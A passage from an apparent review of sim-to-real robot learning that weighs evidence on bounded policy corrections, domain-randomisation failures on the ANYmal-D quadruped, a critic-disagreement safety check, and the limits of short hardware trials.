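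Limiting the correction also lets Yonezawa and colleagues prove that the policy cannot make the vibration grow without limit. The bound they prove on the vibration rises in proportion to the largest correction allowed. The proof assumes that the difference between the nominal model and the real machine stays within a fixed bound, so the guarantee covers a bad policy but not a machine that behaves very differently from the model.

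Neither the bench trial nor the racing trial included a classical adaptive controller, which would update its model during use, and the H₂ controller is not a worst-case design. The trials therefore do not show how learned policies compare with classical methods built for changing or uncertain conditions.

### Unsafe walking that the simulator hides

A randomised policy can also fail because the designer chose the wrong range. Danesh and colleagues describe three such failures for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot:

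- If the simulated robot is too heavy, the policy learns to hold its body too high, and the real robot can tip over.
- If the simulated robot is too light, the policy learns to crouch, which strains the joints and makes the feet more likely to hit things.
- If the simulated floor has too much grip, the policy learns to rely on it, and the robot slips on a real floor.

The simulated return does not reveal these problems, because the policy walks well under the simulator's incorrect values. Danesh and colleagues illustrate the failures but do not report how often they occurred or whether they happened on the real robot. Their account therefore plausibly explains how a badly chosen range causes harm, but does not measure the risk.

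The researchers tested a finished policy on the real robot. Their check for disagreement among critics used ten recordings of that robot, made with a policy they already considered safe. A policy trained with the robot's body mass varied by up to 1 kg either way walked steadily in simulation but failed this check. It passed after they widened the range to 3 kg either way and trained it further. They also widened the range of friction until the policy passed. The robot then carried a 3 kg load over concrete, carpet and terrazzo, and completed every 60-second trial without falling or overheating a motor.

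This shows that the approved policy could walk on these floors, but not that the check prevented an accident. They report no hardware trial of the rejected policy, which might have walked just as well. The load was also at the edge of the training range, so the trials did not test the robot outside that range.

The trials were also too short to rule out occasional falls. A robot that falls once an hour on average would complete three 60-second trials without falling about 95% of the time. The racing comparison was also short, at roughly two minutes per driver for 20 laps.

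Short trials mostly test how a policy copes with constant differences between the simulator and the machine, because parts have little time to wear or heat up. Yonezawa and colleagues expected their bench's damping to have changed with age, and the tendons of OpenAI's hand wore out. To test how policies cope with such drift, researchers would have to run the same policy on the same machine for weeks or months and record every fault, repair and human intervention. Danesh and colleagues tested a sudden change, but only in simulation. When they altered the friction under a running robot partway through an episode, the disagreement among their critic networks rose above the warning threshold.

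None of these machines faced an adaptive opponent either. The racing car, for example, drove alone, so no other driver could learn its usual line and block it.
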